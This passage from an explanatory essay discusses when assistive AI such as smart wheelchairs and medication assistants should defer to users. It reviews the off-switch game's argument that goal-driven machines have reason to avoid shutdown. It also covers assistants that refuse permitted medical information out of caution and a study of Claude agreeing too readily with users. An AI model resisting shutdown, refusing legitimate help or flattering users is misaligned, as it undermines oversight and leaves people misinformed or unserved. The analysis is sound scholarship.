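| Automatic and stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Steering correction had a statistically significant lead over both alternatives when all tasks were combined, but the lead was not significant within any single task. The ranking also changed with the task. Automatic driving did best in the corridor, where residents made a long and often crowded trip every day. It did worst at the table, where some people shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap the tabletop because they didn't trust the chair to brake in time.

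Steering correction probably did well because it kept people moving and let them keep driving. But the ride became jerky when the resident and the operator steered in different directions, and one man felt at first that the correction was spoiling his reverse parking, which he could do himself.

The researchers offered no unassisted mode, because half of the participants had already been refused a powered chair and driving one without help would have been too dangerous. The rankings therefore show which kind of help residents liked best, but not whether they would have preferred no help. The most experienced driver said he wouldn't use the system because it made no difference to his driving. All 50 rankings came from ten people, so a few strong opinions could have influenced them a lot.

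One resident wanted the chair to go where she chose, even if that was the wrong thing to do, as long as it hurt nobody. She wanted this even though she had failed a test drive in an ordinary powered chair and admitted that her judgement wasn't always good. Yet she also thought a chair should take over from drivers who were dizzy or wandering, or who had poor judgement. Her views are consistent if the chair takes over only on bad days. A man with Parkinson's disease similarly said he would let the chair drive when he had trouble moving, and drive himself at other times.

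A wheelchair can let its user steer without becoming less safe. In a test reported in *CoNav Chair*, 21 people without impairments drove along a narrow corridor and had significantly fewer collisions under shared control than in manual or automatic mode. But they could all steer well, so the result may not hold for someone who can't.

Experienced wheelchair users also disagree about whether to trust their own reactions or the chair's. In *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives* (Kairy, Rushton et al., 2014), 12 of them watched a four-minute video of a smart chair. A 25-year-old woman with very good control of her chair trusted her own reactions more than a machine's. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy thought the chair would react faster than he could if someone appeared round a corner. Both may be right about themselves. If so, the same warning should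 be given more weight in his chair than in hers.

### Why uncertainty favours the user

AI safety research offers a more general argument for granting override requests. A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, with machines far more capable than a wheelchair in mind.

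In the off-switch game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person either allows it or presses the off switch. The robot aims only to do what is good for that person, but it doesn't know whether the action would be good for her.

Suppose Joan's chair has planned a detour around a crowded shop aisle. There is a 75% chance that she just wants to get through the shop, which makes the detour worth 4 to her. There is a 25% chance that she is looking for a friend in that aisle, which makes it worth −8. Taking the detour without asking is worth 1 on average (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8), and switching off is worth 0. If the chair waits and Joan chooses correctly, she allows the detour when it helps her and blocks it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth 3 on average (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0).

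Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a person's decision if she always chooses in her own interest. It gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad for her, because her choice gives it information it lacked. A robot that is certain of her wishes gains nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to accept an override if it thinks she might make a mistake. Designers should therefore avoid systems that are overconfident about what users want. But Joan would soon tire of a chair so unsure that it asked about every turn. The model leaves out this burden because it assumes that answering takes her no effort.

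### When the user makes mistakes

The case for waiting weakens if Joan sometimes chooses wrongly. If she does so with probability *e*, whichever choice is right, waiting in the shop example is worth:

0.75 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 8 × e = 3 − 5e

Waiting is worth more than the 1 from acting at once as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. But suppose the chair has better information and is 95% sure that she just wants to get through. Acting at once is then worth 3.4 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.2e, so waiting is better only if she errs less than about 10% of the time. The more a system knows about what the user wants, the less often she can err before acting at once becomes better than waiting.

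Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They suppose that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is how quickly, on average, that probability rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is more uncertain and when her choices follow her interests more closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error, so the approach doesn't depend on this one model of mistakes.

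Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They add that the same argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A man who can't lift a spoon is no more likely than anyone else to be wrong about what he wants to eat, so his paralysis is no reason to refuse his overrides. Joan is somewhere in between, depending on the request. Her memory makes her more likely to be wrong about whether she has taken her tablets, but hardly about which table she wants to sit at.

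*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that does exactly what a person says with one that gradually learns what she wants from her many orders and acts on its best estimate. If her orders are sometimes mistaken, the second robot does better on average, but only by disobeying some of the time. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to reach that advantage, because unreliable orders reveal less about what she wants.

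That result assumes that the robot knows every kind of thing she might care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that was unaware of some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot given extra, irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

Suppose the wheelchair's software scores routes only by speed and distance from obstacles, and assumes people want more of both. Joan steers slowly along the wall of the church hall to look at old photographs of the choir. Her route never scores best, however the software weighs speed against distance, so the software will treat it as a mistake no matter how often she takes it.

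Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and counts how often it would have chosen the same action itself after hearing the order. If it would often have chosen differently, its model of the person is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

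This is good advice for a chair whose software often can't explain Joan's steering. But Milli and colleagues model human error as random noise around sensible choices, and someone with advancing dementia might make the same mistake every day. The check can't distinguish that mistake from a wish that the software doesn't account for.

### What each side knows

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but Joan can't see what is behind her chair. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side knows something the other doesn't, it may not be best for the robot to always defer to the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

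In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
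| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user does best by agreeing only when her computer runs the new version, which gives an average score of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result of running old-version code is mild. If the assistant tells her which code it has, she can refuse exactly the two bad combinations, and the average rises to 2.

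Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can make every decision without any loss. A partial explanation doesn't guarantee this, and can even make it best for the assistant to defer less often. For Joan, being told that there is a step behind her left wheel is much more useful than a beep, because she can combine it with what she knows about the building.

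### A worked example

Suppose Joan's chair stops at the top of the ramp to the church's side door because its sensors indicate a drop along one edge. She thinks the drop is a shadow and asks to go on. Nobody else is near the ramp.

All the numbers here are invented. An ordinary choir evening counts as 0. Tonight there is tea beforehand for a singer who is moving away. If Joan is right about the ramp, she gets there in time, which is worth +10. If she is wrong, the chair tips over, which is worth −40. She has a 75% chance of being right, so granting her request is worth:

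0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5

That seems to favour refusing, but Joan also loses something if the chair refuses. If the front door is open, she misses the tea and arrives a little late for practice, a loss of 1. This is less than the average loss of 2.5 from granting her request, so the chair should refuse. If the front door is locked and nobody hears her knock, she misses the whole evening, a loss of 6, so the chair should grant her request.

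To find the general rule, let *p* be the chance that she is right and *c* the cost of refusal. Granting is better when:

10p − 40(1 − p) > −c

The left side equals 50p − 40, so this becomes:

p > (40 − c) / 50

| Cost of refusal | How likely she must be to be right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 (the front door is open) | 78% |
| 6 (no other way in) | 68% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 40 | 0% |

When a system refuses a request, a user who cannot realistically opt out loses more than one who has another good way to do the same thing. The system should therefore require less certainty that the dependent user's judgement is sound before it defers to her.

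Frailty can instead favor refusal. If Joan's bones were so brittle that a fall counted as −80, the threshold with no other way in would be (80 − 6) / 90, or 82%, and the chair should refuse. Dependence and frailty often go together, but they have opposite effects on whether the chair should refuse, so designers shouldn't treat them as a single trait called vulnerability.

### Problems with the calculation

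Nobody at the top of the ramp knows how likely it is that the chair has stopped for no good reason. That can't be worked out from the false alarm rate alone. LUCI's maker put its rate at about 4%. Suppose this means the chair stops at 4% of safe places. If 10 of every 1,000 places are dangerous and the chair stops at all of them, it also stops at about 40 of the 990 safe ones. Then 80% of its stops are false, and a user who always overrode it would usually be right. If 100 of the 1,000 places are dangerous, only about 26% of the stops are false. The right answer to an override request can therefore differ between a flat shopping centre and an old church with many steps.

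The values are just as uncertain. Joan might count a missed evening as 15 where an engineer would count it as 2. A manufacturer that hears about every tipped chair but never about a missed choir practice is likely to overestimate the harm that refusals prevent and underestimate the harm they cause. Small refusals also add up. If the chair stops at that ramp every week, Joan could have to give up the choir.

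The calculation is still useful for seeing which changes should make a system give way more readily, but the chair should not compute a precise answer and act on it. The calculation also assumes that a system may refuse Joan whenever the total is negative. That is paternalism, interfering with a person's choice for her own good and without her consent, and it needs a justification that the calculation does not provide.

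Harm to other people needs a separate limit. Suppose a child is sitting at the bottom of the ramp. If designers added the child's possible injury to the −40, a large enough loss to Joan from being refused would still justify going on. But being stranded outside a church doesn't entitle her to run into a child. The chair should therefore check the risk to others first and refuse if it is too high, however much Joan loses by waiting. Below that limit, it can weigh the risk to Joan herself. The care-home resident who wanted her chair to obey her unless it would hurt somebody set the same limit.

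The limit on risk to other people can't be zero, because any powered chair in a crowd might bump someone's ankle. A fair limit is the risk people already accept from an ordinary powered wheelchair in the same place. A stricter limit would penalise Joan for having a chair that can measure the danger.

The maker of LUCI, a smart wheelchair system, tells users that the override button "makes sure the user always wins in a disagreement". That suits people who could drive an ordinary powered chair, because pressing the button just makes theirs work like one. But if assessors have judged someone unsafe in an ordinary powered chair, an unlimited override would bring back the danger that worried them, and they might refuse her the smart chair too. She may be able to get a chair only if her overrides are limited. That is a reason to limit some people's overrides, but not to sell every customer a chair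 with the same limits.

### Responses between yes and no

A system can often avoid choosing between obeying and refusing. It can, for example, explain the danger and ask again, which takes a few seconds and may bring out the fact that settles the disagreement. Suppose that Joan's assistant has a record of her taking her blood-pressure tablets this morning, and she says she hasn't. If it asks her to check today's compartment in her pill box, she can find out whether the record is right before she risks taking a second dose.

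Explaining doesn't work when there is no time for it, such as when a car is coming. It can also annoy the user. One woman in the British Columbia study got tired of the chair's voice and wanted it to do its job without explaining. If Joan has understood the warning and confirmed her request, asking her a third and fourth time amounts to refusing without saying so.

Slowing down lets Joan go on while reducing the harm if she is wrong. LUCI similarly slows the chair to walking speed when its sensors can't make out the ground about 2.5 metres ahead, which leaves more time to react if there is a drop. In British Columbia, the stopping mode let residents creep up to a table after the chair had stopped. If creeping down the church ramp cut the possible harm from 40 to 15, because the chair could stop before tipping, granting Joan's request would be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 15, or +3.75. The chair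 should then let her go on even if the front door is open. Slowing down doesn't help where the danger comes from being slow, as on a pedestrian crossing, or where speed is irrelevant, as with a double dose of tablets.

The system might also find a safer route to the same goal. The steering aid tested by Loke and colleagues does this many times a second. When LUCI sharply limits the user's speed, the aid compares 21 directions within 60 degrees either side of where she is pointing. It scores each one for safety and closeness to her command, then picks the best, without going faster than she asked. The settings favour safety, so the chair may turn noticeably away from her chosen direction. The researchers tested the aid with four people who had different impairments and used different controls. All four viewed it positively, but its effects on their driving varied with the person, the task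 and the control device. One of the researchers works for LUCI's maker.

The aid doesn't try to guess where the user is going, which makes it predictable and avoids the kind of mistake the software made about Joan and the photographs. But the user still needs the override button, because the obstacle the aid steers around may be the table she wants to reach. If the detour is longer, such as going round to the front door, it is better for the aid to suggest it and let her decline, since she may know that the door is locked.

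When the risk is too high and nothing else works, the system should refuse and say who can help. Viswanathan and colleagues used prompting software that could call a caregiver, but they set a very high penalty on calling during the trial because they wanted residents to follow the directions instead. They suggest that in everyday use it could alert staff when someone is wandering and not responding to prompts.

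Joan needs help from someone nearby. At the top of the ramp, the chair could offer to call one of the singers already inside, who, unlike Martin in Denver, could check the edge or unlock the front door. If a singer comes, the chair's refusal will have delayed Joan by a few minutes. If nobody answers, continuing to refuse would make her miss the whole evening, so the chair should do as she asked and take the ramp very slowly.

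## Protection and paternalism

Joan forgot her blood-pressure tablet at breakfast. At eight that evening, she asks her AI assistant whether she can still take it. The assistant replies that it can't discuss doses and that she should ask her doctor, whose office closed hours ago. The refusal looks paternalistic, but whether it is depends on what Joan was entitled to know and why the company made the assistant refuse.

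### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically toward another by doing something, or by leaving it undone, if:

1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it; and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

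Dworkin thinks the first condition is the hardest to define. Force and lies clearly meet it, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to have. But suppose a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. He doesn't seem to interfere with anyone's liberty, because the child had no claim to the inheritance. By the same reasoning, a company that sells Joan a chair that can't climb stairs has not restricted her.

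The second condition doesn't require her to object. If her chair's maker capped its speed and never told her, she would have neither agreed nor refused, but the cap could still be paternalistic.

The third condition is hard to apply to machines, which may have no beliefs about anyone's welfare. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) therefore uses the term "robot-mediated" paternalism and judges a robot's behaviour together with the human decisions that produced it. It defines this as a robot taking part in an action meant to benefit a user who either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. This is broader than Dworkin's account because it doesn't require interference with a choice. A robot that played soothing music to calm Joan without telling her why would count. Dworkin's account is more useful here because it distinguishes interference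 from annoyance.

### Checking a choice and blocking it

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

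The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the soft view. When someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but if she then makes a voluntary choice, they must respect it. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, likewise describes a soft paternalist as holding that only a choice that was not substantially voluntary may justify interference. The labels "soft" and "hard" describe views about when interference is right, but they can also describe actions. Stopping the chair to ask Joan whether she has seen the step is soft paternalism, while keeping it stopped after she says yes is hard paternalism.

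According to *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a law article on hard paternalism, Feinberg thought that both kinds of reason always have some weight but can be outweighed by the case for liberty. So someone can accept that Joan's safety is a reason to refuse her and still think the chair should obey.

Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from disagreements about ends. Suppose Joan plans to take two tablets because she thinks the second makes up for the one she missed. She wants to stay well but is wrong about how to do it, so even what Dworkin calls a weak paternalist could step in. If she instead skips the tablet on choir nights because it makes her need the toilet while she is singing, she knows what the tablet does and has decided that the music matters more that evening. Only a strong paternalist, who thinks people can be wrong about what to want, would interfere.

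### Other reasons for the same refusal

A system can refuse a request for reasons unrelated to the user's good. We can look for the real reason by asking what would make the company drop the restriction.

| Why the assistant won't discuss the dose | What would remove the reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joan may not understand the risk | She shows that she does | Soft paternalism |
| Joan may understand and still choose badly | Proof that the dose is harmless to her | Hard paternalism |
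| Joan may give the tablet to a neighbour | Nobody else could take it | Protecting third parties |
| Joan's family may sue | A law shielding the company | Protecting the supplier |

Protecting third parties, as a wheelchair does when it won't run into a child, isn't paternalism, because the aim isn't the user's own good.

A supplier that protects itself against lawsuits isn't being paternalistic either, by Dworkin's definition, but that doesn't excuse it. A paternalist can at least say he was trying to help Joan, while a company that leaves her without an answer to save itself legal trouble has shifted its risk onto her. The company may have good grounds, such as a court ruling that would bankrupt it, but then it should say so and not tell her that the refusal is for her safety. In practice the two motives mix, and Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strong a word for the third condition,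 since people often act for several reasons at once.

Restrictions on AI systems are often also what Dworkin calls impure, meaning that they interfere with more people than they protect. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. If a regulator forbade wheelchair makers to sell a collision brake with a permanent off switch, Joan would find that no such chair existed, though nobody had given her an order. This makes impure paternalism easy to overlook, and it would leave her with nobody obvious to argue with.

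### Doses, falls and defaults

In the case of the missed tablet, Joan has a strong claim to the information, since it concerns her own prescription and is probably in the leaflet in the packet, which is printed too small for her to read. A refusal would only be a nuisance to Martin, who could read the leaflet in a minute. For Joan, it comes close to withholding the answer, at least until the pharmacy opens. She hasn't consented to that, even if Martin ticked a box about medical topics when he set up the account.

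If the company's only motive is her safety, all three conditions hold. As a soft alternative, the assistant could ask which tablet she means and when the next one is due, read her the relevant part of the leaflet, and give her the number of a pharmacist on duty. If her answers suggest that she has confused two medicines, it should tell her so before anything else.

Protecting someone from falls is a harder case. Ghosh and colleagues imagine María, an older woman whose recent stroke has left her with memory, vision and balance problems. She lives alone and refuses both a home nurse and assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea because she wants to look after herself. Ghosh and colleagues say the robot's mere presence would be paternalistic if Matthew imposed it, and so would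 each alert it sent without her consent. They want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two can't agree.

Suppose María accepts the robot, slips in the kitchen a month later, gets up unhurt and tells it to keep the fall private. If it alerts Matthew anyway, it takes away her say over who knows about her life. Whether this is paternalism depends partly on why Matthew wants the alerts. If he wants them so that he can sleep, they serve him. His worry still deserves a response, but a phone call every Sunday might be enough.

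The robot could instead ask whether she is hurt and call for help only if she doesn't reply or her reply makes no sense. A soft paternalist would accept that, because silence after a fall doesn't show that she has chosen to refuse help. Agreeing on the rule beforehand also helps, but María might say in January that the robot should report every fall and in June that it should not report this one. If she is thinking clearly in June, her later wish should count. If her speech is slurred and she may be having another stroke, there is a much stronger case for following the January agreement. Someone has to judge which situation she is in.

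A default is a setting that applies until somebody changes it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised defaults as a kind of "nudge", which steers people predictably without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. For example, more people save when employers enrol staff in a pension and let them leave. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as nudges, so Joan's assistant nudges her all day. Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism because a nudge leaves every option open but aims at the person's own good as she sees it.

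Designers can't avoid defaults, since every powered wheelchair leaves the factory with some top speed. But a default keeps other options open only for people who can change it. Suppose Joan's chair starts in a slow indoor mode, and leaving that mode means finding the third item in a menu. A 40-year-old with good eyesight does this on the first day, so the slow mode is only a nudge for him. Joan doesn't know the menu is there, so the mode is close to a speed limit that nobody told her about. Designers could find out whether the default is a nudge or a restriction by asking people like Joan to change the setting and timing them. If half give up, the default restricts them.

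### Should dependent users get more protection?

The argument for extra protection is that errors do these users greater harm, and that they find errors harder to spot and can't easily recover from them. The argument against it is that these users can't go elsewhere, so every restriction limits them more than it would limit people who can.

Mistakes can do more harm to frail people, but many users who depend on an AI aren't frail. Even for those who are, the risk varies by task. A fall could leave a frail woman unable to walk, but bad advice about a recipe will hurt her no more than anyone else. A healthy 30-year-old who can't use his arms may need extra safeguards on his feeding robot but none on his banking app. Extra protection should therefore depend on the specific danger, not on whether the user is labelled "disabled" or "elderly".

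Errors are often harder to spot, too. Joan can't compare a tablet with its picture, and she can't skim back through an answer that she heard once. But the 97-year-old in the wheelchair trial noticed wrong directions and ignored them. More importantly, a restriction can also be an error, and one that is especially hard to spot. If the assistant leaves the late pharmacy off its list because a designer thought old people shouldn't go out at night, Joan has no way of noticing that it is missing.

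The premise about recovery applies to wrongful refusals as well as to driving errors. A wrong turn in July could leave Joan stranded in dangerous heat, while a healthy commuter would walk to the next bus stop. But if the taxi wrongly refuses to pick her up, she can't drive herself instead. Her difficulty in recovering is a good reason to provide a reserve battery and a phone line with a person on it, but a much weaker reason to refuse more of her requests.

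The opposing premise needs checking for each activity, because some activities have alternatives to the assistant and others don't. If a free pharmacist's phone line were open all night, the assistant's refusal to answer a medication question would delay the user by only about two minutes. A user has no similar alternative when the assistant refuses to move their wheelchair out of the kitchen. As the example of the church ramp showed, refusal does more harm when the user has no other option.

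London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way to write this down, which they adapt from the economist Amartya Sen:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here *x* is the resources a person has, *s* is the conditions in her society and *c* is her own characteristics, such as eyesight. The function *f* is the way she uses her resources, and *b* is what she manages to do and be as a result. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* she could reach by choosing different resources and uses. Joan's failing sight changed *c*, so she can no longer use her car to get to choir in the evening. The driverless taxi adds a resource that gets her there. If the company forbids night rides, Joan's set no longer includes that *b*, while a commuter who can drive loses only one of several ways to reach it.

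London and Heidari also reject the idea that everything in a life can be measured on one scale of value. In their view, people have a claim to function above a minimum in each separate part of life. If that is right, a slightly lower risk of falling can't make up for the loss of all Joan's company, whatever numbers a designer assigns to the two. This would limit the kind of calculation a chair might make at the top of a ramp. London and Heidari don't intend anyone to automate their model, and they expect ethical and technical problems if somebody tries.

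Dependence also affects consent. A commuter who buys an extremely cautious car has in a sense agreed to its caution, because he could have bought another. Joan never made that choice, so the same feature can be paternalistic toward her even if it is a service to him.

Two older arguments favour letting the user make the final decision. Dworkin, in his essay *Paternalism*, finds both in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, partly because outsiders know a person's life less well than that person does. This applies strongly to engineers who set a rule for thousands of people they will never meet, but Dworkin points out that it supports only a presumption against interference, which evidence could overturn. The second is that choosing for oneself has value, though even this argument allows some interference, such as preventing people from selling themselves into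 slavery.

The arguments conflict less than they seem to. The three premises for protection mostly support better information, a pause before something irreversible, and help when things go wrong. The premise against it concerns taking options away. A designer can accept all four by giving Joan more checks and backup than other customers, while requiring a stronger reason to block an informed choice that endangers only her. The arguments can still conflict when no backup exists and the danger is immediate. If a car pulls out behind her chair, there is no time for questions, and braking first is right because nobody can yet tell whether she has seen it.

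### The dignity of risk

In a 1972 article, Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, called this presumption against blocking the "dignity of risk". After visiting services in Denmark and Sweden, he described how they let people take ordinary risks in town, at work and in relationships, while American institutions shielded them from nearly everything. He argued that being allowed to take reasonable risks is part of being treated as an equal, and that overprotection could look kind and still take away a person's hopes.

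The idea later spread to disability services generally and to the care of old people. Australia's 2019 aged-care standards required providers to support people in taking risks that help them live as well as they can.

Perske's claim can mean two things. One is that risk is good for people because they learn from it and gain confidence. That is plausible for a young man learning to use the buses, but less so for an 81-year-old deciding whether to take the stairs. The other is that deciding for oneself is part of a good life even if one learns nothing. Dworkin shows in the encyclopedia entry why this matters when we count benefits. If a person's good consists only of health, income and long life, we can measure whether interference left her better off. If it also includes being respected as an independent adult, a year without accidents may not have been a better one, and we can't tell by counting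 accidents.

A care home that is short of staff can misuse the idea of respecting residents' right to do things alone. Leaving a resident to walk to the bathroom by herself saves the cost of having someone there when she would like an arm to hold. A chair maker could likewise present a poor sensor as respect for the user's independence. The objection is serious because an observer who sees an old woman walking down a corridor by herself may not be able to tell whether she is being respected or neglected.

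One test of whether Joan has chosen a risk is whether she knew about it and had a safer option she could actually use. If the church offers her a ramp with a handrail and she prefers the quicker one without, she is taking her own risk. If there is only one ramp and its edge has been crumbling since spring, the church can't use the dignity of risk to excuse its condition. On Olsaretti's account, her use of that ramp may not even be voluntary. The dignity of risk is a reason not to stop people from taking risks, but it doesn't justify withdrawing help.

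### How stereotypes enter the design

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Paternalistic AI* asks the reader to imagine being 30 and soaking in the bath after a hard day at work. Alarms go off because sensors have alerted your family that you've been in there longer than usual. You pour a glass of wine, and your watch reminds you of the wine you had earlier in the week, mentions your life insurance and threatens to inform your doctor. Most people would find this intolerable, but many would find it reassuring if the person in the bath were 80.

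According to the article, people tend to see the old as warm and likeable but also as forgetful, fragile and incompetent. They therefore pity old people and want to help them, and designers can build these attitudes into a product without any ill will. The attitudes can also enter through the data that an AI system processes.

Ghosh and colleagues describe something similar for disability, calling paternalism ableist when its only justification is that the person is disabled. They apply this to whole products as well as single actions. One example is the stair-climbing wheelchair, which they consider impressive but impractical, and which leaves inaccessible buildings unchanged. They plan a checklist for designers covering who holds power in a project, how the team decides what benefits the user, and how the robot behaves. The work was still in progress in 2024, and neither their paper nor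 the Oxford article measures how common such designs are.

Designers can use the same method as the bath example, changing the age and keeping everything else the same. An 80-year-old may be more likely to faint in hot water, so an earlier alarm isn't necessarily prejudice, but it should depend on the risk of fainting rather than on age. A 30-year-old with epilepsy should be offered the earlier alarm too, and an 80-year-old who swims every morning should be able to turn it off.

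The method also suits language models. A tester can send a model the same hundred questions twice, adding in one version that the user is 81 or uses a wheelchair, and compare how often it refuses, simplifies its answer or tells the user to ask her family. The tester has to choose the questions carefully, because age can properly affect an answer about a dose but has no bearing on how to dispute a phone bill. If an 81-year-old gets a shorter answer about the bill than a user who gives no age, with a suggestion that her son might help, the model is responding to her age rather than her question.

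### When an assistant agrees too readily

Joan tells her assistant that she has felt dizzy all week and is sure the new tablets are poisoning her. An assistant that prioritised not patronising her might say she is right to trust her instincts. That would only appear to respect her choice, because she would be basing it on something false.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for exchanges of this kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could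 lead to one of these outcomes.

A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and reliance on the AI. Finally, software grouped the conversations and wrote summaries so the researchers could see patterns without reading private chats.

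| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and under 1% of those on software development. The model agreed emphatically with what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely, more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did.

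These figures are rough. A Claude model rated Claude's conversations, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. On a four-level scale, it could still have rated many moderate cases as severe. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They would probably miss someone who stopped taking her tablets and fainted a week later.

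Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This finding comes from a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, and those users may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with people's longer-term interests, but also allow that many people simply like to defer. Either way, a company that trains its assistant on ratings risks teaching it to flatter. Joan's ratings could be misleading because they reflect how pleased she was at the time, just as her usage figures are misleading because she can't leave.

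The study doesn't examine dependent users separately, and its definition of dependence fits them badly. It rates reliance as severe when a person can't function without the AI, and its examples are people who ask it whether to shower or eat first. Joan might say calmly that she couldn't manage her tablets without the assistant. She would be describing her eyesight and memory, and needn't have lost confidence in her own judgement. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone or losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful, as with sailors who stopped navigating by the stars when they adopted satellite navigation. But distortion was more common where reliance was higher, so designers of assistants for people like Joan shouldn't assume that their users are unaffected.

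Their framework also counts against an overprotective assistant. They warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower her, even if its intentions are good. If Joan believes the tablets are poisoning her, the assistant should tell her that dizziness can have several causes, some of them urgent, and that stopping the tablets suddenly may be dangerous. It should also help her reach someone who can check. This corrects her beliefs while leaving the decision to her.

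### What the companies' rules ask for

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should care about users' long-term wellbeing and respect their right to decide matters in their own lives. When a legal activity endangers only the person doing it, Claude should generally favor her autonomy, which is close to Feinberg's position. The constitution also allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and Joan would surely endorse her reminders.

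OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, warns against flattery. On medical questions, it says the model should give people information that helps them decide, without giving advice that requires a professional's qualifications. An assistant following that rule could read Joan the leaflet and explain it. But an over-cautious product team could cite the same rule to justify refusing, because information is hard to distinguish from advice when somebody asks about one tablet at eight in the evening.

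Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. It opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company was not yet training models on the code and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the code ranks above the user's preferences and sets red lines that no user can override. For example, the model may not deceive or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. These limits mainly protect other people or keep the model under human control, so they aren't paternalistic, and none would stop an assistant from discussing blood-pressure tablets.

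All three companies distinguish users from operators, the businesses that build products on a model. This distinction matters more to Joan than the companies' general statements about autonomy. Anthropic lets operators narrow what Claude will do but wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. That safeguard works for a commuter, but Joan may have nowhere else to look, in which case she learns only that she can't get help.

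Microsoft's draft would keep models strictly within the bounds that operators set and forbid them to expand their goals. That would stop a reminder assistant from starting to report on Joan on its own. It wouldn't protect her if the operator had built in the reporting and let whoever opened the account turn it on. Martin opened Joan's account, so a model that stayed within its operator's bounds could tell him about every tablet she missed without ever asking her.

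## Decision-making capacity and the role of family and carers

Martin learns that Joan skipped her blood-pressure tablet on three choir nights. He thinks her mild cognitive impairment has made her unfit to manage her medicines, and he wants the assistant to take instructions about them from him. Joan says she knew what she was doing. Whom the assistant should follow depends first on whether Joan can still make this decision.

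### One decision at one time

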